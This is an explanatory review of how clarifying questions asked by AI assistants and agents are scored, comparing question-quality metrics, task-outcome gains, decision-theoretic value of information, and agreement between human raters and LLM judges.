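# Scoring Clarifying Questions by Their Quality or by the Task Outcome

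## What can be scored when an AI system asks a clarifying question

A clarifying question is one that a system asks the user, before or during a task, when a request is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information the system needs to do what the user wants. Chat assistants, search agents and programming agents all ask clarifying questions because people often send such requests. Asking takes the user's time, so developers want to know whether their system asks good questions, and they can use two kinds of score to find out. An evaluator computes a quality score from the question and its context without running the task to its end, for instance by grading relevance or estimating how much uncertainty the answer would remove. An evaluator computes an outcome score from the result of the task after the user has answered.

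Suppose a user tells an assistant with access to her files and mail to "send the report to the team". The report exists as a PDF and as an editable document, and the project's mailing list includes her colleagues and a contact at an outside client. The assistant might ask which format she wants, or whether "the team" includes the client. Both questions are relevant, specific and easy to answer, so a grader with a checklist could well give them the same marks. The consequences of guessing wrong are very different, though. A colleague can convert a file that arrives in the wrong format, but nobody can take back an internal report that a client has read. Decision theory can quantify that difference once someone estimates how likely each wrong guess is and how much harm it would do.

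### The steps of one episode

After the request, the assistant decides whether to ask a question. If it does, it words the question, gets an answer, and acts on the answer by attaching a file and filling in the address line. The outcome is which people receive which file. The user spends effort reading and answering the question, and later checking or repairing what the assistant did. Published scores depend on different parts of this process.

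Some scores depend only on whether the model asks a question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) uses an LLM judge (a language model that grades questions, answers or results against written criteria) to sort replies by whether the model refused, asked or answered. Under its criteria, "Could you clarify?" counts as asking just as much as a question that spells out two possible meanings.

To score the wording of a question, *CLAIM* (2026) compares it with a reference question for each request. An LLM judge checks whether both questions concern the same missing piece of information, and an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, measures how close they are in meaning. Neither step requires anyone to answer the question. The scores depend on the choice of reference, so a benchmark whose reference asked about the file format would mark the question about the client as wrong.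 Older metrics that counted shared words were cruder. *Alexpaca* (Toles, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking whether Beethoven was born before 1800 and asking for his birthday. The two questions have few words in common, and the one about 1800 is probably much easier for a person to answer.

Everything from the answer onwards is the territory of outcome scores, and somebody has to supply the answer. Usually that is a simulated user, a language model that answers in place of a person and usually has access to the complete request. The solver is the model or agent that then carries out the task. Toles and colleagues built a simple version of this arrangement. They took trivia questions that need several facts, deleted one of the facts, and let a model ask for what was missing. An answering model returned one fact from a pool, and the solver attempted the trivia question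 with and without it. The difference is the task gain:

task gain = R(x + a) − R(x)

Here x is the request without the clarification, a is the answer, and R is the score of the solver's result. If R ranges from 0 to 1, the gain ranges from −1 to 1, and it is negative when the answer lowers the solver's score.

*AM-Bench* (2026) uses a shortcut to estimate how much agents gain from asking for clarification. When an agent explicitly asks, the benchmark replaces that run's outcome with a reference from three runs of the same model on the fully specified task. The estimate includes negative changes as well as positive ones. It ignores the content of the request, so a vague question gets the same credit as a precise one, as if either had obtained all the missing information.

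A metric's name does not always show which step it depends on. In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2025) had one model ask about vague supply-chain queries such as "What is the forecast?", a simulated user answer, and an LLM judge grade the dialogue. The judge scored whether the system noticed the ambiguity, whether its questions were relevant and clear, and how many turns it took. It also scored "overall task success", but this measures whether the system's final rewording of the query matches the simulated user's full query, not whether the system returned a correct forecast. The metric is therefore closer to an outcome score than relevance is, but it does not measure the outcome itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled all three roles, so it is unclear whether a judge from a different model family would have given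 the same scores.

User satisfaction can be scored separately. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who received clarifying questions were more satisfied with the response and more willing to use it unchanged, but they also spent less time checking it. Satisfaction ratings can therefore rise for reasons other than a better result.

### One question, a policy, or a whole system

A score can rate a single question, as when a grader prefers a question about the client to one about the format. It can also rate a policy, which is the rule or habit that determines when the system asks. Judging a policy requires both requests that need clarification and requests that do not, since an assistant that always asks would look perfect on the vague ones. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), two models trained to ask did so on 94% and 100% of the vague tasks in one benchmark. On the clear tasks, they answered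 without asking only 62.5% and 50% of the time, while the Qwen model used for comparison always answered directly. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an unneeded question burdens the user.

A whole system includes the solver too, and its score reflects how well it searches, writes or programs as well as how well it asks. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, kept these apart. They wrote 211 multi-step search tasks with ambiguities planted along the way, and a simulated user released a prepared clue when an agent asked for it. Their question accuracy covers only the questions a model actually asked. Detection F1 covers the policy: it combines the share of ambiguous points at which the model asked about the right thing with the share of its requests that were warranted. Final accuracy covers the system. Four of their models, running without any hint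 that the tasks might be ambiguous, show how far these can diverge:

| Model | Questions per task | Question accuracy | Detection F1 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.84 | 93.8% | 61.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 0.81 | 87.8% | 64.5% | 40.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 39.6% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.07 | 94.7% | 16.0% | 12.3% |

Qwen3.6-Max had the best question accuracy of all the models tested and the worst final accuracy, because it almost never asked. (At 0.07 questions per task it asked about fifteen questions in total, so its lead on question accuracy rests on very little.)

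### Expected and realised usefulness

The usefulness of a single question can mean either its expected usefulness before the answer arrives or the usefulness of the answer it actually receives. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, compared several rival measures of expected usefulness from psychology and statistics and noted that they all weight the usefulness of each possible answer by its probability and add up the results.

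Suppose the assistant would by default email the whole mailing list, including the client, and this is nearly always what the user wants. It asks whether to include the client, the user replies "yes, everyone", and it sends the same email it would have sent without asking. The task gain is zero, or slightly negative if the user's time counts. The question was still sensible, because the less likely reply would have prevented a serious mistake. Van Rooy, in *Utility, informativity and protocols*, shows that a question has zero expected value only if none of its possible answers would change what the agent does, so one answer that changes nothing is not enough.

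Human graders may make the opposite mistake. *Uncertainty and Denial* notes that people often want information even when it cannot affect their decisions, so a rater asked for an opinion might approve of a question even if every answer would lead to the same mail. This is a conjecture that needs to be checked against the rating studies.

Outcome scores have a similar problem, because on many tasks asking a question cannot improve the result. In the 2023 data of Toles and colleagues, at least one available answer would have raised the solver's score in only 27.6% of the examples. In the rest, the solver might have memorised the deleted fact, or might have failed even with it. Newer agents still face this limit. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) gave a programming agent descriptions of software faults with information removed, and it fixed 22.4% of them, compared with 41.6% when the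 descriptions were complete. On net, then, asking could have helped with only about one fault in five, and a good question about any of the others would have shown no gain. The gain on a single task is therefore weak evidence about the question asked, and evaluators need averages over many tasks.

Expected usefulness also depends on whether the person being asked can answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that a question about the internal state of a program's cache manager may target the right information and still be useless, because the person who reported the fault has no way of knowing the answer. The user in the report example can answer both questions without looking anything up.

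### What each kind of score is for

The case for quality scores is that developers can compute them from a log of questions, without running any tasks, and use them to identify what is wrong with a question. For example, a developer might find that an assistant's questions are clear but request information the user has already given. The developer then knows what to fix, which a drop in task success would not reveal.

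Outcome scores measure what the user wanted, which was for the right file to reach the right people. A well-phrased question that doesn't help with that only wastes her time. This seems a very strong reason to use outcome scores when comparing two systems that someone might deploy. But Toles and colleagues warn that a task gain holds only for a particular answering agent and solver, so changing either one could change how the systems rank.

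The choice between scoring the questions and scoring the outcome is most awkward in training. A developer who wants a model to ask better questions would ideally reward it for task success. Vijayvargiya and colleagues rejected this approach because each set of questions would require a full run of the programming agent, up to 30 steps of thousands of tokens each, and the final pass or fail would not show why a question had helped. They instead rewarded properties of the questions and used outcome data to weight each type of missing information. Such a reward is useful only to the extent that those properties predict task success.

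Doubts about that link predate current assistants. *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (2020) had a language model generate clarifying questions and answer them itself, and used both kinds of evaluation, calling them "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". In cases where a clarification had turned a wrong final answer into a right one, the paper found that the model was using knowledge people would not consider helpful. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, makes the more general point that good scores on individual steps do not necessarily mean satisfied users.

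### What agreement would mean

If quality scores reliably predicted outcomes, developers could use them in place of outcome scores, which take more work to obtain. Here, the two kinds of score agree when they rank the same questions, or the same systems, in the same order.

The usual measure is correlation, written r, which expresses how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two rise together in exact proportion, at 0 there is no straight-line tendency, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one set that a straight line through the other accounts for. *Evaluation of a question generation approach using semantic web for supporting argumentation* gives two examples from ratings of computer-generated discussion questions for students. On one topic, relevance and usefulness correlated at 0.76,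 so relevance accounted for somewhat more than half of the variation in usefulness. On another topic the correlation was between 0.14 and 0.17, so relevance accounted for only 2 to 3% of the variation and was close to useless for predicting usefulness.

Rank correlation applies the same idea to places in an order. It suits this subject because marks out of five and changes in task success have no common scale. With n items and no ties, the formula is

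ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's place in one ranking and its place in the other. Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1.

Quality scores can agree with task outcomes at one level and not at another. Question-level agreement means that questions with higher quality scores bring larger task gains. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) tests for this by comparing an LLM judge's marks for each question with the change in the task metric after that turn. System-level agreement means that systems with higher average quality scores also achieve better results. Averaging removes much of the luck in single answers, so scores and outcomes could agree across systems even where they don't agree for individual questions. They could also agree across systems for a reason unrelated to asking, since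 a more capable model will tend to both write better questions and solve tasks better.

In Tao and colleagues' search results, the system-level rank correlation between question accuracy and final accuracy is about 0, calculated from the published figures for the ten models with complete data. Between detection F1 and final accuracy, it is about 0.94. Ten models is a small sample, and removing Qwen3.6-Max alone raises the correlation for question accuracy from 0 to about 0.35. The 0.94 probably overstates the benefit of better detection for any given model. When Tao and colleagues added a prompt that told the models to watch for ambiguity, average detection F1 rose by almost 20 points, from 45.3% to 64.9%, but average final accuracy rose by only 5, from 28.6% to 33.7%.

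## Theory: information gain and expected utility

A system can estimate how useful a question will be before the user answers it if it has probabilities for the things the user might want. It can calculate how much uncertainty the answer would remove, or how much the answer would improve its action. The second calculation also needs a number for how good or bad each possible result is, and these numbers can reverse the ranking of two questions.

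### The formulas

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. Let W be what the user wants and p(w) the probability of one particular possibility w. Then

H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

where the sum runs over all the possibilities. The result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is 0 when the system already knows what the user wants and highest when every possibility is equally likely.

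An answer a to the question q leaves some entropy behind, written H(W | a), which the system computes from the probabilities it should hold after hearing a. Information gain is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it, weighting each answer by its probability p(a):

IG(q) = H(W) − Σ p(a) H(W | a)

Nothing in this formula refers to what the system will do with the answer. For the expected value of a question, let U(d, w) be the utility of taking action d when the user wants w, on any scale where higher is better. Without asking, the system's best choice is the action with the highest average utility. After an answer it can choose again. The expected value is the difference:

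EV(q) = Σ p(a) max_d E[U(d, W) | a] − max_d E[U(d, W)]

Here E is an average weighted by probability, and max_d means the value for whichever action makes that average highest. Meder and Nelson (2012), in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, use the same quantity under the name "utility gain". Subtracting the cost of asking, c(q), gives the net value:

net value(q) = EV(q) − c(q)

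The subtraction works only if cost and utility are on the same scale. *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017) states the same condition for the equivalent formula for deciding how much medical data to collect. For an assistant, somebody has to decide how many points of task quality a minute of the user's time is worth, and the theory doesn't show how.

### The report example in numbers

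Suppose that, for the request to "send the report to the team", the report exists in four formats and the user is equally likely to want each one. The probability that she wants the client included is 0.1. The penalty is 1 point for a wrong format, 20 points for a wrong recipient list, and 1 point for each question asked. Her reply to either question fully answers it.

| | Format question | Recipient question |
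|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 2 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Chance of a mistake without asking | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Cost of a mistake | 1 point | 20 points |
| Expected value | 0.75 points | 2 points |
| Net value | −0.25 points | 1 point |

Four equally likely formats have an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the reply removes all of it. The entropy for the recipients is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits. The format question therefore scores more than four times as high on information gain.

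Without asking, the assistant would pick any format and be wrong three times in four, for an expected loss of 0.75 points. It would also leave the client out and be wrong one time in ten, for an expected loss of 2 points. An answer to either question removes all of the corresponding loss, so the recipient question is worth more than twice as much as the format question, and it is the only one worth more than the 1 point deducted for asking. If the two losses add up, clarification can gain at most 2.75 points, so three separate questions at 1 point each would leave the user worse off however good they were.

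Penalizing both kinds of wrong list by 20 points is crude, because the assistant can fix a mistaken omission by sending the client a copy later. Suppose the penalty is only 2 points for wrongly leaving the client out, but still 20 for wrongly including them. Leaving the client out is now a safe default, and the value of the question drops from 2 points to 0.2, well below the penalty for asking. The question is worth most, about 1.8 points, when the client is 91% likely to belong on the list, because the two possible mistakes then have the same expected penalty. At 50%, the question is worth exactly 1 point, just enough to offset the penalty for asking. Entropy is highest there, so an assistant that asked when it was most uncertain would ask at the wrong times.

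These results depend on the assistant's probabilities. With the original point values, an assistant that put the chance of the client belonging on the list at 1% instead of 10% would value the question at 0.2 points and wouldn't ask it.

### How many episodes an evaluator needs

An evaluator who doesn't trust such probabilities can run the task with and without the question and measure the task gain. The trouble is that the recipient question changes nothing in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth it saves 20 points. The gain therefore has a mean of 2 points, and its standard deviation, the typical distance of a single result from the mean, is

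√(0.1 × 20² − 2²) = √36 = 6 points

The standard error, the typical error of an average over n episodes, is 6/√n. Reducing it to 0.5 points takes (6/0.5)² = 144 episodes. Even then, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 3 points, so its lower end would be about equal to the penalty for asking.

The format question is far easier to measure. It saves 1 point in three cases out of four, with a standard deviation of 0.43, so six episodes are enough to estimate its mean with the same relative precision. A small test will therefore often favour the wrong question. With 20 episodes, there is a 12% chance that the client never belongs on the list. In that case, the recipient question shows no gain, while the format question still shows a gain of about 0.75.

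Outcome scores become noisier as the mistakes a question prevents become rarer and more serious. If the client belonged on the list one time in a hundred and a wrong list cost 200 points, the question's expected value would still be 2, but the evaluator would need about 1,600 episodes. For such questions, a calculation from estimated probabilities may well be more reliable than a modest number of trials, but only if the estimates are accurate. These episode counts assume that nothing else varies between runs, but a real solver sometimes succeeds or fails by luck, which adds noise.

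### Why a free answer should not hurt

For an ideal reasoner, the expected value of a question is never negative before subtracting the cost. Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, give a short proof for an answer that reveals the uncertain fact exactly. Imagine a table with a row for each action and a column for each thing the user might want, filled with utilities multiplied by probabilities. Without the answer, the reasoner must choose one row and add up its entries. With the answer, it can take the best entry in every column. The sum of the best entries cannot be smaller than the sum of any single row:

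Σ p(w) max_d U(d, w) ≥ max_d Σ p(w) U(d, w)

A reasoner can always ignore an answer and act as it would have without it, so having the answer cannot lower its expected utility.

The result also holds when answers are unreliable, provided the reasoner knows how unreliable they are. Suppose the user misreads the question about the client and gives the wrong reply 5% of the time. The assistant should still follow her reply, which lowers its expected loss from 2 points to 1. The question is then worth 1 point, half its earlier value and just enough to cover its cost. At an error rate of 10% it is worth nothing, because a "yes" leaves the client equally likely to belong on the list or not. At 15%, an ideal reasoner would leave the client out whatever she replied. An assistant that took every reply at face value would have an expected loss of 3 points, compared with 2 if it hadn't asked.

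That assistant breaks one of the proof's conditions, which is that the reasoner weighs each answer correctly against what it believed before. A language model isn't guaranteed to do this. The proof also requires the reasoner to choose the best action after every answer, including the action it had already planned when that is still best. A language model normally can't fully set a reply aside, because the exchange becomes part of the text from which it generates everything that follows. Finally, the proof assumes that getting an answer uses up no resources, but a question uses up some of an agent's limit on steps or on the length of text it can process, if it has one.

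Poh and Horvitz also require that the uncertain fact not depend on the reasoner's decision. This is reasonable for the format of a file somebody has already asked for, but a user who had not thought about the client may form a view because the assistant brought it up.

Some experiments have found that asking clarifying questions lowered performance. If asking does so on average over many tasks, at least one of these conditions failed, probably because the solver handles answers badly or the user, real or simulated, gives misleading answers.

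Poh and Horvitz also prove that if one fact affects the outcome only through a second fact, learning the first can't be worth more than learning the second. To find out about the client indirectly, the assistant might ask whether the report is for an internal meeting. If the meeting matters only because it determines who should get the file, asking directly who should get it is worth at least as much. The indirect question can still have the higher net value if the user finds it much easier to answer.

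### When the two measures agree

Information gain equals expected value for one particular utility. Suppose the system's whole task is to give a probability for each possibility, and its utility is the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gave to the truth. If it reports its real beliefs, its expected utility before asking is Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), which is −H(W). After an answer it is −H(W | a). Averaging over the answers and subtracting gives

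EV(q) = H(W) − Σ p(a) H(W | a) = IG(q)

This utility suits a weather forecaster, who gets some credit for saying 60% when it rains, but not an assistant that has to attach one file, because the file is either right or wrong.

If all that matters is whether the system picks the right possibility, the expected value becomes the expected rise in the highest probability. Psychologists call this probability gain:

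PG(q) = Σ p(a) max_w p(w | a) − max_w p(w)

In the report example, the format question raises the probability of the most likely answer from 0.25 to 1, a gain of 0.75. The recipient question raises it from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.1. The format question therefore also scores higher on accuracy. The recipient question scores higher only when the gains are multiplied by the stakes, which are 1 point for the format and 20 points for the recipient.

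Other tasks require different measures. Jackson and colleagues show that when the system must estimate a number and the loss is its squared error, the value of information is the expected reduction in variance. Asking how many people will attend a meeting would fit this case if the loss from booking the wrong room grew steeply with the size of the error.

Even when the stakes are equal, information gain and accuracy can favor different questions. Nelson used a computer search to find cases where the two measures disagree strongly. In one, the task is to tell whether a creature is a "glom" or a "fizo", when 70% of the population are gloms. One can ask whether it wears a hula hoop (57% of gloms and no fizos do) or whether it drinks iced tea (95% of gloms and 56% of fizos do).

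| | Hula hoop | Iced tea |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.2813 bits | 0.1577 bits |
| Probability gain | 0 | 0.0991 |

A "yes" to the hula hoop question proves that the creature is a glom, which was already the best guess. A "no" leaves a glom and a fizo about equally likely, so the guess still doesn't need to change. Either answer changes the probabilities without improving the decision. A "no" to the iced tea question, however, makes a fizo about 80% likely, and switching the guess to fizo in those cases raises accuracy from 70% to 80%.

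How often measures rank questions differently depends partly on the number of questions. Nelson generated random probabilities, with the two kinds of creature equally common, and checked whether several measures ranked all the questions identically. They disagreed in 7% of cases with two questions, in most cases with six, and in more than 99% with fifteen. These figures overstate how often information gain and accuracy conflict, because the comparison included two measures that behave very oddly.

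Diagnosticity and its logarithm rate an answer by how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other. A question gets an infinite score if it has any chance, however small, of ruling out a hypothesis completely. Nelson shows the consequences with data on about 500 passers-by on a university campus, where the task was to guess each person's gender from one feature. Asking about hair length would lead to a correct guess 93% of the time, and asking about a skirt only 52%, barely better than chance. Yet the skirt question has infinite diagnosticity because no man in the sample wore one.

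### Which measure people follow

If people judged questions by expected value, developers could use human ratings instead of calculating it. Psychology experiments give little reason to expect that people judge questions this way.

Nelson asked students to rank four questions about gloms and fizos by usefulness. Of the 148 who gave usable answers, 32% ranked them in exactly the order given by information gain, and 27% in exactly the order given by probability gain. Random ranking would match each order about 4% of the time. Nobody's ranking matched the order given by diagnosticity. The result rules out diagnosticity fairly convincingly but does little to distinguish between information gain and probability gain.

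*Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) tested which of these measures people follow. Students learned to classify images of plankton by trial and error until they had mastered the probabilities, which typically took 700 to 1,100 trials. They then had to classify more plankton after looking at only one of two features. In two of the four conditions, one feature had the higher probability gain and the other the higher information gain. In both, 82% of the students mostly looked at the feature with the higher probability gain, which was the one that improved accuracy. When people instead read the same probabilities as words and numbers, only 27% and 30% chose that feature. So the measure people appear to follow depends on how they learned the probabilities. Somebody who rates an assistant's questions on a screen, with no experience of how such requests usually turn out,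 is perhaps closer to the people who read the probabilities.

Both experiments treated all mistakes as equally bad. Meder and Nelson also used plankton, but in one of their environments a correct answer for one species paid twice as much as a correct answer for the other. If the smaller reward is 1 unit, their published probabilities imply that one feature raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points and the expected payoff by 0.005 units, while the other raised accuracy by 0.3 points and the expected payoff by 0.12 units. People who had learned from feedback about the true species kept choosing the feature that improved accuracy more, even when the other would have earned them more money. People who had learned with the unequal payoffs from the start chose the more profitable feature, but kept choosing it after the payoffs became equal and it was no longer the better choice.

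In *Does the utility of information influence sampling behavior?*, Markant and Gureckis (2012) also penalized gathering information. Sixteen students searched for a letter shape hidden on a grid, losing 1 point for each square they uncovered and 2 points for each square they later coloured wrongly. For all sixteen, information gain was a better predictor of which squares they chose than expected savings in points. The students did take the penalty for uncovering squares into account, since they uncovered more than they needed in only 4% of games. They seem to have judged well when to stop, but less well which uncertainty would lose them the most points. Both models evaluated only the next square to uncover, so the comparison does not account for students who planned several moves ahead.

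These participants were choosing questions for their own use, and their tasks, which involved plankton and grids, were very different from office requests. But if raters have similar habits, they will undervalue a question like the one about the client, which removes little uncertainty but prevents a serious mistake. They may also approve of questions whose answers cannot change what the assistant does. Nelson discusses an earlier study in which people gave positive ratings to medical tests that could not improve the diagnosis. The researchers called this an "information bias". Nelson points out that the bias largely disappears if information gain is the standard, because some of those tests do reduce uncertainty. Whether such ratings are mistakes therefore depends on what the question is for. They would be mistakes for an assistant's questions, because an assistant asks in order to act.

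### A formula for ranking questions

An early attempt to apply expected value to clarifying questions came from Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*. They worked with posts from three technical help forums, where readers often ask for missing details, such as the version of an operating system, before they can help. Their model ranks candidate questions by

score(q) = Σ P(a | x, q) U(x + a)

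Here x is the post, P(a | x, q) is the probability that its author would answer question q with a, and U(x + a) is the utility of the post with that answer added. Rao and Daumé call the score the expected value of perfect information, but it doesn't subtract the utility of going ahead without asking, as the standard formula for the expected value of information does.

The missing term doesn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for every question about a given post. But without it, you can't tell from the score whether any of the questions is worth asking. In the report example, if utility is minus the expected loss, the format question would score −2, because the risk of a wrong recipient list would remain, and the recipient question would score −0.75. These scores rank the questions correctly, but the assistant can recover their expected values of 0.75 and 2 points only by subtracting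 −2.75, the utility of not asking. It could then weigh those values against the burden of asking.

Adding the missing term to the 2018 model would not have been simple. The model retrieved the ten most similar posts, always including the original, and took its candidates from the questions readers had asked there and the answers the posts' authors had given. It estimated the probability of each answer from how close the texts were in meaning, and the published formula does not require these probabilities to add up to 1. A question could therefore get a high score partly because it resembled many of the other candidates.

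Rao and Daumé define utility as how much more complete the post would be with the answer, which is also not a direct measure of task outcome. They trained a neural network to give a value near 1 to the question and answer that actually followed the post and near 0 to the other nine pairs. They acknowledge that many of those nine were good questions. The network was in effect learning to recognise what somebody had asked. That is reasonable evidence of what a helper needed to know, but it doesn't show that the answer solved anyone's problem.

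To test the rankings, Rao and Daumé hired ten people with experience administering Unix-based systems. For each of 500 posts, two of them each chose the best of the ten candidate questions and marked any others that would be acceptable. The model's top question was one of the experts' best choices for 27.7% of posts, compared with 25.2% for a neural network that used the same inputs without the formula and 17.5% for a random order. When the original question was removed from the candidates, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant, so the results give little evidence that the formula itself improved the rankings.

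The experts often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15 on which question was best and 0.58 on which questions were acceptable. No ranking could have matched both experts very often, so the test had limited power to tell a good formula from a mediocre one.

Language models have since replaced the networks of 2018, and some developers have trained them with information gain as a reward. Rao and Daumé had in mind a tool that would suggest questions while people were still writing their posts, so that they would get help sooner. Their experiment did not measure whether people got help sooner.

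## Rating studies: scores given to the question itself

Developers can grade the question itself even without probabilities or utilities. A program can compare it with a human-written question for the same request, people can rate it, or an LLM judge can grade it against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

### Word overlap

The two standard overlap metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, come from machine translation and summarization. BLEU measures precision, the share of the generated question's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference question. The common version, BLEU-4, uses sequences of up to four words. ROUGE usually measures recall, the share of the reference that occurs in the generated question. Both run from 0 to 1 and compare the two questions without using the request.

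Suppose the reference for the report example is "Should the client get the report?" One assistant asks about the client in other words, and another asks about the format. Counting single words gives:

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team include the outside contact? | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Should the team get the report as a PDF? | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The question about the wrong thing wins easily. All that the first question shares with the reference is the word "the", twice.

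Even when two people ask the same clarifying question, their wording overlaps enough to score only well below 1. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two authors independently wrote a clarifying question for each of 20 ambiguous requests. A manual review found that both versions asked about the same thing and offered the same options, yet BLEU-4 between them was only 0.57. The F1 score for single words, which combines precision and recall, was 0.774. A system with a BLEU-4 of 0.57 might therefore already be as good as a person. Two people who had not worked on the same project would probably overlap even less.

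Older studies of ordinary questions, generated from passages or images, found that word overlap poorly predicts how people rate a question. *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems* (2018) found no statistically significant linear correlation between BLEU-4 and human ratings on any of three datasets. In *RQUGE* (2022), BLEU-4 correlated with ratings of relevance at 0.21, 0.39 and 0.10 on three datasets, accounting for at most 15% of the variation. BERTScore, which compares embeddings instead of exact words, did about as well as ROUGE.

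The best-known warning against scoring clarifying questions with BLEU or ROUGE comes from Zamani, Quispe and colleagues (2020) in *MIMICS*, a large collection of questions that the Bing search engine showed its users. They "strongly discourage" using these metrics on generated questions because the scores correlate poorly with quality and user satisfaction. They published no figures for this, though results for ordinary questions suggest the same. Researchers kept using the metrics, and *PAQA* (2024) proposed both for clarifying questions.

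One result favours scoring the question itself. *Towards Asking Clarification Questions for Information Seeking on Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Feng and Lipani, 2023) compared four systems that asked about a user's circumstances before answering questions such as whether a business could use a payment service. The four systems ranked in the same order on BLEU, ROUGE and the share of correct final answers. But each system wrote both the questions and the answers, so a better text generator would probably do better on all three measures.

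### Human ratings

Human raters read the request, and the MIMICS procedure also controlled what they saw at each step. Each item was a pane from a Bing results page, with a question and up to five clickable answers. Trained annotators first skimmed a few pages of search results to learn what somebody typing that query might want. They then graded the question as Good (2), Fair (1) or Bad (0), with the candidate answers hidden so that helpful options could not raise the grade of a poor question. A Good question had to address the different possible intents accurately and be fluent and grammatical. The annotators then saw the candidate answers and graded them as a set, and finally they graded the search results for each answer. At least three people graded each pane, and the majority label became the final grade.

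Fewer than 350 of the dataset's 2,832 panes have graded questions. The other 2,490 used the stock line "select one to refine your search", which the annotators did not grade. Graded questions of the form "What would you like to know about ...?" averaged 1.94 out of 2, even though they are about as unspecific as a clarifying question can be. The exact figure is doubtful because other averages in the same paper are too low to be consistent with it. The quality labels also did not track clicks, since longer queries attracted more clicks on the pane but got lower ones.

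Most studies use a cheaper procedure. In *Ask what's missing and what's useful* (2021), three crowd workers saw each question in context and marked, yes or no, whether it was relevant and whether it was fluent. They also compared questions from two systems and chose the one that would be more useful to a potential product buyer or to the other person in a technical support dialogue. The workers were not in either role, so they had to guess what would help.

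Feng and Lipani used almost the same items, and their raters chose the new system's question as more useful 71% of the time, against 29% for the best older system. The new system's final answers were right 41.2% of the time, against 39.7%. These figures are compatible because a preference share measures how often raters preferred a question, not by how much, so many slight improvements could produce a share of 71%.

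Studies of raters usually report kappa, as Rao and Daumé did for their experts. Its formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

MIMICS reports an overall kappa of 0.63, which appears to cover the answers and result pages as well as the questions. PAQA's annotators rated 100 questions, with agreement of 0.68 on whether a question sounded natural and 0.79 on whether it was relevant. Rao and Daumé's experts agreed somewhat less on which questions were acceptable, and only slightly better than chance on which of ten was best. People seem to agree fairly well about whether a question is acceptable and much less about which of several is best. A developer comparing two modern systems mostly needs to know which question is better, because both systems will usually write acceptable ones. In PAQA, 94 of the 100 questions had the top mark for naturalness, so a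 better system could hardly have scored higher on that scale.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the criteria and the material to grade in a prompt. For *CLAIM*, GPT-5 received the user's query and two anonymized replies and returned a win, tie or loss. *When and What to Ask* provides a separate checklist for each request. In one example, the researchers removed details from a medical exam question about a sick boy, and the checklist consists of those details, including his exact age, his vital signs, his gestational age at birth and where he comes from. This is far more specific than asking whether a question is "relevant", but some of the removed details may make no difference to the diagnosis.

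Judges agree with people reasonably well on simple distinctions. *AmbiSteer* (2026) used a judge to decide whether a model's reply to a question about an image asked for clarification and, in a similar check, whether it listed several interpretations. On 100 replies from each of two datasets, the judge's kappa with two human annotators was between 0.76 and 0.80. The two humans' kappa with each other is available for only one of the datasets, where it was 0.93. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) had a GPT model grade the clarifying questions themselves, and its grades agreed with people's 84% of the time, for a kappa of 0.66. By the formula above, chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement.

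Agreement is much lower on finer scales. In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Cohere's Command R+ and Mistral 7B on 1,034 panes that crowd workers had already labelled, drawn from 306 Bing queries. The models received the workers' guidelines and gave marks from 1 to 5 for overall preference among the panes for a query, for quality, and for three aspects: how much of the query's possible meaning the pane covered, whether its options were distinct, and whether the most important options came first. The study compared these marks with the majority label of three workers.

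The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The highest value for any single model was 0.38, by GPT-4o on coverage. The highest was 0.26 on overall quality and 0.16 on the order of the options. Much of the disagreement was between neighbouring marks. Of the 259 panes to which people gave five stars for preference, GPT-4o gave five stars to 30 and four to 133. The labels also changed with the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and with the wording of the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku was among the steadiest models when the temperature changed, but rewording the prompt changed its coverage labels more than it changed GPT-4o's.

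| What the raters judged | Who agreed with whom | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which of ten questions is best (Rao and Daumé) | Two experts | 0.15 |
| Whether a question is relevant, three levels (*PAQA*) | Human annotators | 0.79 |
| Whether a reply asks for clarification (*AmbiSteer*) | LLM judge and humans | 0.76–0.80 |
| Quality of a clarifying question (*Clarify or Answer*) | LLM judge and humans | 0.66 |
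| Quality of a search pane, five levels (Tavakoli and Zamani) | Best LLM and crowd majority | 0.26 (weighted) |

The models in the last row date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well do better. The 2026 checks don't settle this, because they used easier scales and different material.

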